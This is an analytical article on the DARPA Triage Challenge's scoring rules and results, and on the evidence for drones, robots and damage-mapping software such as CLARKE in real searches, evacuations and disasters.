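A points system tells engineers which mistakes matter, so it shapes what they build. In 2024, a wrong answer cost no more than a blank, so Team Chiron's network could safely fill in every field. DARPA introduced penalties in 2025:

| Field | Correct | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | +4 | −2 | 33% |
| Breathing distress | +4 | −2 | 33% |
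| Eyes, speech, movement (each) | +2 | −2 | 50% |
| Head, torso, arms, legs (each) | +1 | −1 | 50% |
| Heart rate, breathing rate (each) | +1 | 0 | 0% |

The last column shows where the expected gain equals the expected loss. For severe bleeding, for example, 4 × 1/3 = 2 × 2/3.

The penalties worked against guessing in some fields. Speech has four possible answers, so a random guess lost a point on average. Chiron's network was right about speech 37% of the time in 2024, and under the new rules those answers would have lowered its score.

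For severe bleeding, however, the penalty was too small to discourage guessing. With only two possible answers, a coin flip is right half the time and earns an average of one point per casualty. PRONTO's bleeding detector was right about half the time on the team's own images, so it would have earned about the same.

The scoring did not penalize wrong vital signs, so it rewarded teams for making up a number when a sensor failed, even though a medic would be better off with no reading than with an invented one.

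Speed earned a modest bonus in 2025 and mattered much more in 2026. In 2025, a report was worth up to 25 points. A team got three extra points for locating a casualty in the first five minutes of a run, two in the next five and one in the five after that. It could also earn up to five points for assessing a casualty early.

### The 2026 final: four gates

The final took place from 5 to 13 November 2026. Teams began with four "gates", each of which tested one skill. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) set a minimum standard for each gate's $12,500 prize:

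| Gate | Task | Limits | Minimum for the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find and locate casualties | 5 machines, 15 minutes | 60% found, with software steering at least 60% of the time |
| 2 | Give each casualty a first category | 2 machines, 5 minutes | 60% correct |
| 3 | Report injuries, alertness and evacuation priority | 3 machines | 60% of evacuation priorities correct |
| 4 | Measure heart rate and breathing rate | 2 machines | Both rates correct for three casualties |

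Software had to do all the triage, so team members couldn't mark a casualty on a picture or confirm or reject a category. Ground robots had to stay at least 2 m from every casualty, measured from the nearest part of the robot, so RoboScout couldn't use its camera arm to get closer. Drones weighing between 300 g and 5 kg had to stay 6 m away.

#### Finding casualties

In Gate 1, a team earned a fraction of a point for each casualty it reported, equal to the fraction of the run remaining at the time of the report. A false report lost the team half of what a correct one would have earned at that moment. DARPA divided the total by the number of casualties and multiplied by 100.

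Take an invented run with 20 casualties. A team finds ten at minute 3 and five at minute 9, misses five, and makes four false reports at minute 3. Its score is

100 × (10 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.5 × 0.8) / 20 = 42

A team that found all 20 casualties at minute 9 and made no mistakes would score only 40. DARPA's formula therefore gives a higher score to a fast drone that misses a quarter of the casualties than to a slower one that finds everybody. Whether that is right depends on which casualties the fast drone misses, and for the reasons given earlier, they are likely to include many of the worst injured.

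Reporting a possible casualty is better than not reporting it if the chance that it is real exceeds one in three. Waiting for a second look before reporting can be better still. If a drone detects something at minute 3 and a second look would settle whether it is a person, it is worth waiting up to six minutes at 50% confidence, but only up to 40 seconds at 90%. Teams therefore had good reason to estimate confidence properly, which few of the systems described earlier did.

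The formula also makes merging two casualties a worse mistake than duplicating one. A team that merges two people into one record loses everything it could have earned for one of them. A duplicate matches no one, so it presumably loses the team half as much, as a false report does. But teams couldn't submit duplicates freely, because DARPA capped the number of casualties a team could report and kept the cap secret to discourage guessing.

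#### The first category

For Gate 2, DARPA gave teams the casualties' positions in advance, so that a team which was bad at searching could still show how well it assessed people. The software chose one of five categories:

- urgent because of bleeding, needing treatment within 5 minutes
- urgent because of an airway or breathing problem, needing treatment within 10 minutes
- not urgent and able to walk
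- not urgent and unable to walk
- dead

The scoring worked as in Gate 1, where a team lost half a point for a wrong category and could not correct it. The penalty was the same whether a team reported that a man with a broken ankle could walk or that a woman with a cut artery was dead. A team tuning a program for this gate would therefore have no reason to guard against undertriage in particular.

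#### Injuries and evacuation priority

Gate 3 gave equal weight to injuries, alertness and evacuation priority, and did not reward speed. For injuries, the score D was the number of correct reports divided by the sum of correct reports, false reports and missed injuries. To raise D, a team should report any injury whose probability is above D / (1 + D), so a team with a score of 0.5 should report any injury that is more than one-third likely. This rule accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer injuries, which suits triage because a medic can dismiss a false alarm by looking.

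DARPA's definition of evacuation priority is more surprising, because it depends almost entirely on alertness:

| Priority | DARPA's test |
|---|---|
| 1 | Alive, but neither moves nor speaks |
| 2 | Movement and speech both abnormal |
| 3 | Alert, but can't walk |
| 4 | Can walk, or is dead |

As under START, someone who can walk despite a gunshot wound to the chest goes in the last group. An alert casualty who can't walk is priority 3, even with a badly bleeding spleen. A person who can't walk and moves normally but whose speech is confused fits none of the four groups. DARPA probably chose alertness as a criterion because role-players can act confused but can't lower their blood pressure.

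RoboScout's AI system, Morty, uses information from real trauma cases to estimate evacuation priority, Fabbretti reports. The competition compared its answers with a rule about alertness. A good score would therefore show that the robots could recognise confused and unresponsive people, but it would be little evidence of whether Morty can identify who needs an operation.

#### Vital signs

In Gate 4, a robot could ask a role-player to keep still for up to 30 seconds. A blank again scored the same as a wrong answer, so teams lost nothing by guessing. The minimum standard for the prize was very low. DARPA accepted heart rates within 5 beats a minute and breathing rates within 3 breaths a minute. If 20 resting casualties had heart rates spread evenly from 60 to 90 and breathing rates from 12 to 20, a program that always answered 75 and 16 would be within both tolerances for about five of them.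 DARPA made this harder by including role-players at different levels of activity, but a team could still qualify without measuring much.

### The lane with medics

The four best teams after two rounds of gates advanced to the human-machine teaming lane, provided that they had a working app for medics and that software had steered their machines for at least 60% of each run through Gates 1 to 3. Each team made two runs by day and two at night. Each team's best day score and best night score counted, and the top two teams competed in a championship with one run each.

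Each run began with the drones alone. Ground robots and medics could enter ten minutes later. The medics carried phones that showed where each casualty was, whether the case was urgent, and whether the person had severe bleeding or breathing distress. Each team had at least an hour before the run to show the medics its app. Casualties with life-threatening injuries began to get worse as soon as the medics could enter, and each had a preset time after which nobody could save them. If a medic reached a casualty with enough time left for treatment, DARPA counted that casualty as treated.

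DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* gives the weights. The results in this example are invented:

| Part of the score | Weight | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent casualties treated in time | 20% | 7 of 10 | 14 |
| Rapid location by machines | 25% | 60% of the maximum | 15 |
| Rapid triage by machines | 25% | 40% of the maximum | 10 |
| Evacuation priority | 15% | 60% correct | 9 |
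| Evacuation bonus | 15% | 6 of 8 seats filled correctly | 11.25 |
| Total before bonus | 100% | | 59 |
| Autonomy bonus | +15 points | Software steered for 62% of the run | 15 |
| Final score | | | 74 |

The evacuation bonus is the share of seats on the first vehicles that a team gives to priority 1 casualties. DARPA announced the number of seats, between 4 and 12, before each run.

If another team does equally well at everything else, but its medics reach all ten urgent casualties in time and its software steers for only 58% of the run, it scores 65. The team that lost three people wins by nine points because the autonomy bonus is all or nothing and is worth three-quarters as many points as reaching every urgent casualty in time.

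The grand prize went to the team with the highest combined score, in which timely treatment accounted for only 20 of the 115 points available. DARPA describes the prize as going to the team with the "most lives saved", which may be true of the winner but can't be inferred from the prize alone.

Half of the main score depended on how quickly the machines located and classified people. For classification, only the first 15 minutes counted. If that clock started with the run, as it did in the gates, a correct category was worth only a third of its full value by the time the medics and ground robots entered, so most of those points were available only to drones, which had to judge bleeding and breathing from several metres away. Teams had a strong incentive to classify each casualty quickly from the air and use ground robots for the details that the evacuation score required.

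DARPA gave a team credit for a casualty's evacuation priority only if the team had also submitted certain details about the casualty, including alertness and at least one vital sign. In this lane, DARPA didn't score whether those details were correct.

### RoboScout's win and DART's gates

RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize and the vital-signs gate. DART won the $500,000 second prize and the other three gates. UAS-DTU and Guardian Angel took the prizes for the best self-funded teams across all the gates.

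DARPA's list of winners gives no scores, unlike its tables for the earlier events. If DARPA applied the minimum standards, DART found at least 60% of the casualties in Gate 1, put at least 60% in the right category in Gate 2, and got at least 60% of evacuation priorities right in Gate 3. By the same standards, RoboScout needed to measure only three casualties correctly to win its prize for vital signs.

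The team with the best components lost, perhaps because usefulness to medics may differ from accuracy. Medics can act on only a small part of what the machines report. If two medics each need two minutes per casualty, including the walk, they reach 15 people in 15 minutes. At an incident with 54 casualties, whether those 15 include the ones who are bleeding to death matters far more than whether the software has correctly classified the other 39, but Gate 2 counted all casualties equally. The app also matters, because a correct category doesn't help a medic who can't tell which doorway the casualty is behind.

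The site could also have suited RoboScout. Violante describes a scenario in which a tornado hit an outdoor market, leaving casualties on open ground and in collapsed buildings, basements and cars. RoboScout's three robot dogs could enter such enclosed places after its drones had surveyed the area.

But chance is a serious alternative to all of these explanations. Each team had only one run in the championship, and if two teams were equally good, each would win such a contest half the time. A change of scenario can also matter a lot. In 2025, DART clearly beat RoboScout by day but lost to it at night. RoboScout had to get through the semi-finals, so it wasn't a weak team that got lucky, but its win is still poor evidence that its system helps medics more than DART's does. Semi-final scores, broken down by the five parts of the formula, would be much better evidence, and DARPA presumably has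 them.

### Did the machines double the number of casualties found?

Fabbretti reports in one sentence that medics with the machines found all the simulated casualties in the final, while medics without them found about half. If true, this would be the best evidence yet that robotic triage is worth having. Fabbretti credits the news site Infobae for the article but does not attribute the figure to DARPA or the University of Maryland.

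DARPA's own documents don't support the claimed comparison with unaided medics. The rules for the final describe no run by unaided medics, and the scoring doesn't compare teams with one. DARPA's description of the event and its list of winners don't mention a comparison either. DARPA may have organised one outside the scored runs, or a team member may have described an informal trial, but the number of runs, the time limit and how the medics were chosen are unknown.

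Each of these could change what the figure means. In the lane, drones searched for ten minutes before the medics went in. If unaided medics entered at the same point and stopped at the same time, the comparison would reflect the ten-minute head start as well as the quality of the machines. Drones can often reach a scene before medics can safely enter it, so the head start is a real advantage, but a drone that only streamed video to an operator would have it too.

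"Found" is also ambiguous, because a casualty might count as found for aided medics as soon as a marker appeared on a phone, while unaided medics would have to walk up to the person.

Unaided medics found only about half of the casualties, which is surprisingly low. In the British field test of the Ten Second Triage tool, crews without machines missed only four of 370. People usually find nearly everyone if they have time, so the low figure suggests a short time limit, a very difficult site or both. The figure for aided medics is surprisingly high, given that DARPA would have awarded the prize for finding casualties to a team that found 60% of them.

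The strength of this comparison depends on the number of runs, not the number of casualties, because one medic's decision to search the wrong building first could account for a dozen missed people. A result of 54 against 27, with 54 casualties per run, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. With three aided and three unaided runs, there would be a 5% chance that every aided run beat every unaided one even if the machines made no difference.

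A proper comparison would have been fairly cheap to add, since DARPA had already paid for the site and the role-players. It could have sent pairs of medics through the same course, randomly assigning the machines to some pairs, and counted how many urgent casualties each pair reached in time. Until DARPA or one of the teams publishes such a comparison, the claim is not good evidence that robots double the number of casualties found.

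### The 40% figure

DARPA required software to steer at least 60% of the time for a team to qualify for the medic lane, win the prize for finding casualties or earn the 15-point bonus. Humans could therefore steer for at most 40% of the time on teams that met this requirement. Fabbretti also reports that the robots still needed human supervision for about 40% of their routes. This looks like a misreading of the rules, and someone may have reported the limit as a measured result.

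The figure could still be a real measurement. DARPA timed human steering by recording how long anyone stood in a marked zone around the controls, so it has the data. Teams also had good reason to use most of their allowance, because steering by hand for 39% of a run carried no penalty. But DARPA hasn't published a figure for any team, and it would be quite a coincidence if the measured average equaled the limit.

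"Supervision" would be the wrong word because DARPA would count a whole run as autonomous even if a person watched the machines throughout, ready to take over, as long as they stayed out of the marked zone. The allowance covered only driving and flying, since the rules banned human help with triage throughout.

### What a staged incident leaves out

DARPA had good reasons to test the machines at staged incidents and under time pressure. Violante notes that triage is hard to improve because nobody can study real disasters like laboratory experiments. At a staged incident, organisers know what is supposed to be wrong with each casualty and can give every team the same scenario. Jeremy Pamplin, the retired Army doctor who managed the programme, calls today's triage methods "time consuming and fragile", which explains the emphasis on speed. The time pressure also matches the teams' aims. RoboScout's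 leader, Derek Paley, told Maryland Today that the team wants to help when there aren't enough medics to see everyone in the first ten minutes.

DARPA was much more interested in software that recognises signs of injury than in new robots, so teams that weren't competing for the medic lane could carry their sensors through Gates 2 to 4 by hand. A good result from such a team shows that its software can assess a casualty, but not that a robot could get the sensors to the casualty. The ban on internet access was more realistic, because disasters often cut connections.

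Still, the design makes several things easier than they would be in a real emergency. The biggest is that nobody's condition in the medic lane changed until minute 10, so nobody died while the drones searched. DARPA defines severe bleeding as needing treatment within five minutes, and in a real attack many of those casualties would be dead before the medics entered. The challenge would still credit a system that found them at minute 8.

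The injuries are also mostly ones that cameras can see, and internal bleeding is rarely included. A casualty counts as bleeding severely if blood is flowing or pooling, or if there is blood on at least four regions of the body. Software that mostly looks for red would do well on the second criterion, but it would be wrong about a person covered in someone else's blood. In 2024, DARPA ran a virtual competition for obstacles and injuries that it couldn't reproduce on a physical course, but it dropped that part after the first event.

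The sites were also prepared. Staff wore yellow vests and helmets so that software could avoid reporting them as casualties, and teams received maps of zones without casualties. Every doorway had a square metre of clear space behind it where a drone could hover. DARPA could delay a run because of strong wind or heavy rain, and it excluded uncontrolled fire, hazardous materials and extreme temperatures. According to Fabbretti, about 500 volunteers took part in the final, so the casualties varied widely, but each team saw only a few scenarios.

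The competition also did not measure whether casualties would have survived. A medic who arrived in time earned the point whether or not a tourniquet would have held, and the preset times of death were the organisers' estimates. Putting a casualty on the first evacuation vehicle counted as correct if the casualty met DARPA's definition of priority 1, but no hospital treatment followed to show whether the choice helped.

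## Use in real searches and disasters

No published account appears to describe a machine that ranked casualties at a real incident. When the 2026 review *Unmanned aerial vehicles in prehospital emergency care* discusses drone triage, its examples are a proposed system and a simulated car crash. An army could have used such a ranking in secret, but in documented operations machines have made smaller decisions or none at all:

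| What the machine decided | Documented real use |
|---|---|
| Nothing about casualties, because people steered it or watched its video | Common, including evacuation robots in Ukraine |
| Which images might show a missing person | Searches in Japan (2023), Italy (2025) and Australia (2026) |
| How badly each building was damaged | Hurricanes in Florida (2024), among others |
| Where to search next | None found, only field experiments |
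| Which casualty to help first | None found |

The autonomous version of airborne optical sectioning, the thermal method for seeing through leaves, comes closest to a drone that chooses where to search. It changed its route according to what it detected, but Venkat and Anjali report that its 38 finds came from 17 field experiments, not real searches. In real searches, people still set the search pattern. The Norwegian Police, for example, developed search techniques for their drone crews that aim for a clear line of sight and enough pixels on the missing person.

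### Drones that carry a camera

In many reported rescues, a drone takes a camera to roughly the right place and a person does the rest of the work. In November 2026, two boys wandered away from home in Prescott Valley, Arizona. Police and fire officials credited a drone with finding them in under 30 minutes (Wirtz, 2026, *Drone finds 2 missing boys in Prescott Valley ravine and creek*). A month earlier, firefighters in Columbia, Missouri, used a drone to find someone who had called 911 before dawn while lost and having a medical emergency (Shiner, 2026, *Firefighters use drone to find injured person in woods*). The search area was probably small in both cases, which made it easier to search by drone. Neither report shows how long a search on foot would have taken.

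News reports also rarely cover flights that found nobody or never took off. A Swedish study, *Drones providing live video to dispatch centers during time-critical incidents* (Kristiansson, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues, 2026), recorded both. It followed one automated drone near Gothenburg for six months in 2025. The drone carried a defibrillator and a camera to suspected cardiac arrests, traffic accidents and fires in an area with about 63,000 residents. Software checked the weather, the airspace and the drone's condition before each flight and calculated the route. A remote pilot supervised, and medical dispatchers could aim the camera.

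The drone delivered video for 45 of 169 alerts (27%) and was the first or only responder in 44 of those 45. Its median time from dispatch to arrival was 4 minutes 24 seconds, compared with 8 minutes 50 seconds for ground crews. Medical dispatchers gave the video a median usefulness score of 3 out of 10, while fire dispatchers gave it 7, though from only six responses. Overhead video can show how far a fire has spread but reveals little about a patient's condition.

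### Software that flags possible people

On 23 June 2026, two hikers failed to return from a walk in Australia's Snowy Mountains. Police asked Fire and Rescue NSW (2026) for a drone, which began a grid search as darkness fell. According to the agency, the drone's software identified the pair in the bush, and its thermal camera zoomed in to confirm this. The operator then used a spotlight to guide a ground crew to them.

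This search found living people, but the hikers were signalling to the drone with a red light on a phone. An operator watching the video might well have noticed the light without the software.

The software's contribution is clearer in the search for Nicola Ivaldo, a hiker who had been missing in the mountains of Piedmont, Italy, for nearly a year. The national alpine rescue corps announced in July 2025 that it had found his body. Fox News reports that drones flew about 50 m above the terrain, covered 183 hectares of cliffs and loose rock, and took more than 2,600 photographs. Software then marked "suspicious spots" for people to check, and one of them was his helmet, according to NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet*. A program that looked only for human shapes could have missed it. Rain and fog delayed the recovery, which would have mattered far more if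 he had been alive. Neither account gives the number of false alarms.

False alarms created a lot of work in the 2023 search for Patricia Wu-Murad in Japan. She disappeared on 10 April. Police searched for three days with 26 officers, helicopters and dogs, but did not use drones because the tree canopy was so dense, according to *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023). Her family then hired private teams, whose drones began filming on 23 April. On 3 May, the family asked the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR) for help.

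CRASAR's researchers ran two kinds of software on the 18,759 images, and people then looked at everything it flagged. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* reports that a program that looks for unusual colours flagged 5,234 images, none of which seemed worth sending to the searchers. Two versions of a person detector flagged 1,522 and 1,377 images. The researchers sent four of these to the searchers as possible leads, but none led to the missing person. At ten seconds each, the 8,133 checks, some of them of the same image, would take about 23 hours.

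The colour program would have flagged nearly every image if the researchers had not discarded some results, including any patch smaller than 209 pixels (about 14 by 14). This filter could also have removed a distant person or a dropped piece of clothing.

### Evacuation robots in Ukraine

In Ukraine, ground robots fetch wounded soldiers from places a rescue crew could not reach safely. People choose the casualty and steer the robot by radio.

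In January 2026, a soldier of the 53rd Mechanized Brigade was stuck behind Russian positions with a gunshot wound. The brigade tried eight times to get him out before a medical battalion joined the operation, according to *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026) by ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's own news outlet. The battalion used a MAUL, a ground robot with an armoured capsule for the casualty. Militarnyi's *UGV MAUL with Armored Capsule Rescued Wounded Soldier* adds that the units lost two robots before the eleventh attempt succeeded. The route was 64 km long and the mission took six hours.

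*Robot rescue*, in the British Army's magazine Soldier, describes what seems to be another mission, in which a MAUL fetched a soldier who had spent a month about 30 km behind Russian lines with a shattered foot. A mine blew off one of its wheels on the way, but the operators could still control it. Militarnyi's *UGV Armored Pod Rescued Wounded Soldier During Evacuation at Frontline* reports that, on a different route, an attack drone hit an evacuation robot that had been carrying a wounded soldier for about 4 km. The capsule protected him, and soldiers from a neighbouring unit took him the rest of the way.

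Most of these details come from the units themselves, which have little reason to publicise missions that failed. The January operation would count as one success in a list of rescues, although it took eleven attempts. One soldier told Euromaidan Press that attack drones are the main threat to ground robots. A robot that loses its radio link or satellite navigation can also leave a wounded passenger stranded. In May 2026, troops told Euromaidan Press that there were practically no purpose-built evacuation robots on the market, so units used cargo robots instead. The MAUL, which began with a request from the medical battalion, is an exception.

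Because a mission to retrieve one soldier takes six hours, commanders have to choose whom to send the robot for, and they should consider its chance of getting through. Suppose hospital care would raise soldier E's chance of survival by 0.6, but the robot has a 0.5 chance of bringing him back. The expected gain is 0.3. If care would raise soldier F's chance by 0.4 and the robot has a 0.9 chance of success, the expected gain is 0.36, so F should come first, even without counting the risk of losing the robot. None of the triage software described earlier includes this risk.

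### Earthquakes, floods and collapsed buildings

Agencies often use drones to map damage after large disasters. In *Challenges and Research Directions*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) count at least 16 disasters with documented drone use, including the 2021 collapse of an apartment block in Surfside, Florida. Machine learning does not appear to have been used to grade the damage in any of them.

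After the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, software graded building damage from satellite images, according to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025). Each pixel in such an image covers 30 to 50 cm of ground, so a person lying in the open takes up only a few pixels. In *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) know of only two damage-grading systems for drone images that have been used in real disasters. One, from Spain, processed four maps after the 2024 floods in Valencia, and the other is CLARKE, from Texas A&M University.

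Civilian ground robots are at an earlier stage. In October 2026, responders in El Paso, Texas, tested a remotely controlled robot dog with cameras and an arm for the US Department of Homeland Security, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026). The test assessed equipment for hazardous places and did not involve an actual rescue.

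### CLARKE

CLARKE (Computer vision and Learning for Analysis of Roads and Key Edifices) grades damage to buildings and roads. It works as follows:

1. A drone photographs an area from directly above. Its crew uses a laptop to stitch the photographs into one map in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude.
2. The crew uploads the map or takes it on a drive to a data manager, who is usually somewhere else.
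3. Software lays known building outlines from Microsoft and roads from OpenStreetMap over the map.
4. A neural network grades the pixels. For each building, software adds up the results inside the outline and chooses one label: no damage, minor damage, major damage, destroyed or unclassified.
5. The data manager checks the labels, corrects outlines that are out of place, and sends the results to emergency managers.

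The colours on the finished map run from green for no damage through yellow and orange to red for total damage, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The results also come as a spreadsheet of addresses. Developer Robin Murphy told DRONELIFE (2025) that agencies want different formats, with one asking only for the spreadsheet and another only for the map.

#### Accuracy

The data come from ten disasters, mostly hurricanes, in which 130 people labelled 21,716 buildings by damage. Manzini, Perali and Murphy trained eight networks on six of the disasters and tested them on 4,092 buildings from the other four. This is a fair test because the next disaster will also be new to the software. The best network had a macro F1 of 0.554, against 0.175 for random guessing. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five labels, so the "destroyed" label counts as much as the "undamaged" one even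 if few buildings are destroyed.

A later figure looks much better but is weaker evidence. In May 2026, drone teams from Florida and Missouri took part in a disaster exercise, and CLARKE graded 320 buildings on nine of their maps. Manzini and colleagues report a *micro* F1 of 0.834 and call the building-assessment software mature. When every building gets exactly one label, micro F1 is the share of correct labels, here 267 of 320. Only 31 of the buildings had any damage, so a program that labelled all 320 undamaged could have got as many as 289 right, or 90%.

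The result therefore doesn't show that CLARKE can recognise damage. The researchers call the exercise a weak test of the network, but they found it useful for checking false alarms because their training maps all came from disaster areas. The exercise used a different network design from the one that did best in the 2025 test. The design it used had a macro F1 of at most 0.372 in that test, and the researchers give no newer figure. CLARKE's mistakes in the exercise included leaving a large factory and some buildings in shadow unclassified.

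The road software clearly failed, marking 35% of road length as damaged when the true figure was about 5%. On one map, it marked nearly 80% as totally damaged. Slightly misplaced road lines made it grade the grass beside the road, and it mistook shadows and dark tar for damage. Manzini and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that it wasn't ready for operational use. A month later, Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026) still promoted CLARKE as a way to find routes around damaged roads, without mentioning that conclusion.

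#### Hurricanes Debby and Helene

In August and September 2024, CLARKE graded 415 buildings in Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. The computing took 18 minutes in total, but usable images arrived about a day after the flight each time, mainly because the internet connection was poor. After Helene, one map had to be driven to the emergency managers, and CLARKE couldn't process it until the drone crews had gone home.

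At Dekle Beach, the crew shrank a map to send it sooner. Each pixel then covered 25 cm, compared with under 2 cm on another map from the same hurricane. The researchers judged the resulting labels invalid and didn't send them out, so fewer than 415 labels reached emergency managers. When they later used the full-resolution map, 82.6% of the labels changed. Correcting the building outlines changed 39.1%. Both percentages match whole numbers out of 46, the number of outlines that Manzini and colleagues corrected, so they probably come from a single small settlement. They measure how often two runs disagreed, not how much accuracy was lost.

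The team also ran CLARKE on images that a crewed aircraft took of flooding in Pennsylvania after Debby. It performed poorly there, probably because its training images included no mountains.

The developers' claims about speed mostly leave out the time it takes to get the images. Murphy told DroneXL (2025) that CLARKE can assess 2,000 homes in seven minutes, which is over 12 times as many per minute as in Florida. This may be possible in a dense neighbourhood, since the software took over two minutes to process a map with no buildings. But even in the 2026 exercise, with mobile networks intact, uploading a map took about an hour, while processing it took three and a half minutes.

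By November 2026, 125 responders from 63 agencies had trained on CLARKE, according to Texas A&M University. In a survey after an earlier course, only nine of 21 respondents expected to use it in the 2025 hurricane season, while eleven answered "maybe" and one "no". Florida planned to use the building software in the 2026 season. As of their 2025 paper, Manzini and colleagues had not measured whether it improved any decision or helped anyone survive.

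#### How a damage map redirects responders

CLARKE can change who gets help first, even though it doesn't detect people. A manager with five rescue teams and a list of 400 addresses will probably send the teams to the addresses marked red. The manager is then using damage as a proxy for the expected number of casualties in each area, which is what a search planner needs to know.

A damage map can be a poor substitute for knowing where people are hurt. Suppose a beach street has 20 destroyed houses, but only one person stayed through the storm. Inland, 60 houses have minor damage, and 120 people were at home because nobody had told them to leave. If 5% of them are injured, there are six casualties inland and at most one at the beach. Teams following the map would go to the beach. Adding evacuation records, emergency calls and the number of residents would correct this, and a manager who knows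 the area may make the same correction without software.

Drone photos taken from above can also miss damage, such as a flooded ground floor under an intact roof. Crews fly mainly where managers already expect damage, so the map should mark areas nobody has photographed. Otherwise, a manager could easily mistake a blank area for an undamaged one.

Wrong road labels can delay help even when an ambulance is sent to the right address. In the exercise, CLARKE wrongly marked roughly 30% of road length as damaged. If a route has five stretches, each with an independent 30% chance of a false label, the map shows all five as clear only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Real errors cluster, so the true figure would differ, but an ambulance could still take a long detour around an open road.

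### Drone searches compared with ground searches

Drone manufacturers often publish the number of people their products have rescued. *Drones Help Search*, a Crisis Response Journal report on a drone trial, quotes a manager at the drone maker DJI who put the worldwide total at "at least 160 people". Such counts come from an interested party, leave out searches where the drone found nobody, and can't show whether a ground team would have found the same person. Some research also relies on them. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* states that drones have led to the rescue of hundreds of missing people, and its source is DJI's own rescue map.

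The trial that DJI helped to run was more informative than its count. In 2018, DJI, the European Emergency Number Association and the training company Black Channel sent randomly selected teams to find simulated victims in Ireland and Wales. EENA's *Drone Efficacy Study Project* puts the total at 50 missions. DJI reports the results:

| | Teams | Found the victim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 20 | 17 | 85% |
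| With a drone | 30 | 23 | 77% |

With so few teams, the difference in finds could easily be due to chance. The successful drone teams were faster, but that comparison leaves out the seven that found nobody. Because a bleeding casualty must be both found and found quickly, a fair comparison would measure the share of victims found within a set time, such as 15 minutes. DJI deserves some credit for publishing a result that doesn't favour its product. It attributed the lower find rate to undeveloped search procedures.

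Later work supports that explanation. The US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association describes a study in which drone teams often took longer than expected to prepare. Planning the search before take-off was essential, and standardised training mattered more than whether team members already knew each other.

Drones may help more in steep terrain. Eurac Research, an Italian institute, simulated 24 missions with mountain rescuers in the Bletterbach Gorge, at the sites of real accidents, and concluded that drones save time there. People on foot take a long time to get a view into a gorge, and casualties can't call for help because phones have no signal. This result may not carry over to a forest.

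Another randomised simulation, *The potential use of unmanned aircraft systems (drones)* (2017), compared a line of searchers on foot with a drone-assisted search for an unconscious person on snow. It also examined motorised transport for the rescuers, so any time saved in reaching the victim could have come from the vehicle as well as the drone.

*Drone Applications for Emergency and Urgent Care* (Sanz-Martos, López-Franco and colleagues, 2022) reviewed six controlled studies published up to 2020. In the three that covered searching, drone teams reached victims sooner or covered more ground. Drones didn't improve accuracy in either of the two triage studies, and in one they made triage slower.

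That slower result came from a simulated crash with 40 paramedic students, and the 2026 review mentioned at the start of this section reverses it. The review gives 3.63 minutes as the drone group's average triage time by day and calls this faster than standard triage. Sanz-Martos and colleagues report that triage with the drone took about 3.5 minutes longer. Their account is more plausible because the review gives its figure with a p-value, which applies to a difference between groups, not to an average. Drone triage could still finish first if the drone arrives more than 3.5 minutes before the ambulance, as the one in Gothenburg typically did.

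### Why operations fail

The Swedish study has the clearest count of why drones don't fly. Of the 169 alerts, 49 came outside the system's operating hours of 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. The drone also stayed in its hangar for 64 of the other 120:

| Reason | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Weather | 17 |
| Technical or procedural problems | 16 |
| Airspace restrictions | 13 |
| Drone not yet ready after an earlier flight | 10 |
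| No suitable place to lower the defibrillator | 8 |

A drone that only searches wouldn't need a place to lower a defibrillator, but the other causes would still apply. Some would be worse in a disaster, because storms cause many disasters and rescue helicopters need the same airspace.

**Weather and darkness.** Even when drones can fly, bad conditions can keep them from detecting people. *AegisBench* (2026) tested person detectors under conditions such as haze, smoke, rain, muddy water and darkness. In low light, three types of detector found nobody in either of two datasets, and lowering the confidence threshold didn't help. Results on real night images from drones were similar. An operator who sees no alarms may conclude that an area is empty, so software should warn when an image is too dark to search. Thermal cameras avoid much of this problem, as the Australian search suggests.

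**Batteries.** One drone can't cover a scene continuously because it has to land and recharge. The Swedish figures don't list battery problems separately, but the ten alerts that came too soon after another flight show a similar limit. After a disaster that cuts the power, crews need a generator or a large stock of charged batteries.

**Radio links and data.** The Swedish drone used four modems on several mobile networks at once, but its video was still interrupted in 9% of completed flights. Mapping requires far more capacity. Drone teams at recent disasters collected 47 to 369 GB of images a day, which would take 10 to 82 hours to send at 10 megabits a second, so crews often carry drives by hand instead.

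Processing images on the drone or on a laptop beside it would avoid most of this delay. The autonomous thermal drone already worked this way, sending only its detections over the radio. This is harder for CLARKE because someone with machine-learning expertise has to check the results, and drone crews rarely include such a person. A crew could first send the labels, with small pictures of the buildings that had the least certain labels, and send the full map later.

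Some deployments have had too few analysts to handle the software's output. After Hurricane Debby, one mapping specialist at the emergency operations centre had to handle the damage files and was soon overloaded, so the developers added spreadsheets and PDFs that anyone could open. In the search for Wu-Murad, people had to check thousands of false alarms. More drones would worsen this shortage unless the software also became more selective, because each extra flight produces more images for the same few people to check.

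## How responders use and check machine rankings

A medic who sees one red marker and several yellow ones on a phone will probably go to the red one first. The ranking behind those colours may be minutes old or partly guesswork, so the medic needs a way to tell when it is wrong.

### From the robot to the medic's phone

The University of Pennsylvania's PRONTO system is a good example because Hughes and colleagues describe the whole route:

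1. A program on the robot waits for the results from each sensor and combines them into one report.
2. The robot stores the report in its own database. When it has a strong radio link to another machine, the two databases copy each other's new entries, so a report can pass from robot to robot until it reaches the base station.
3. The base station converts the report for the Team Awareness Kit, a map app that soldiers and emergency crews already use, and shares it with the medics' Android phones.
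4. Each casualty appears on the map as a marker coloured by priority category, and a panel summarises all of them. Tapping a marker opens the full report with a picture of the casualty.

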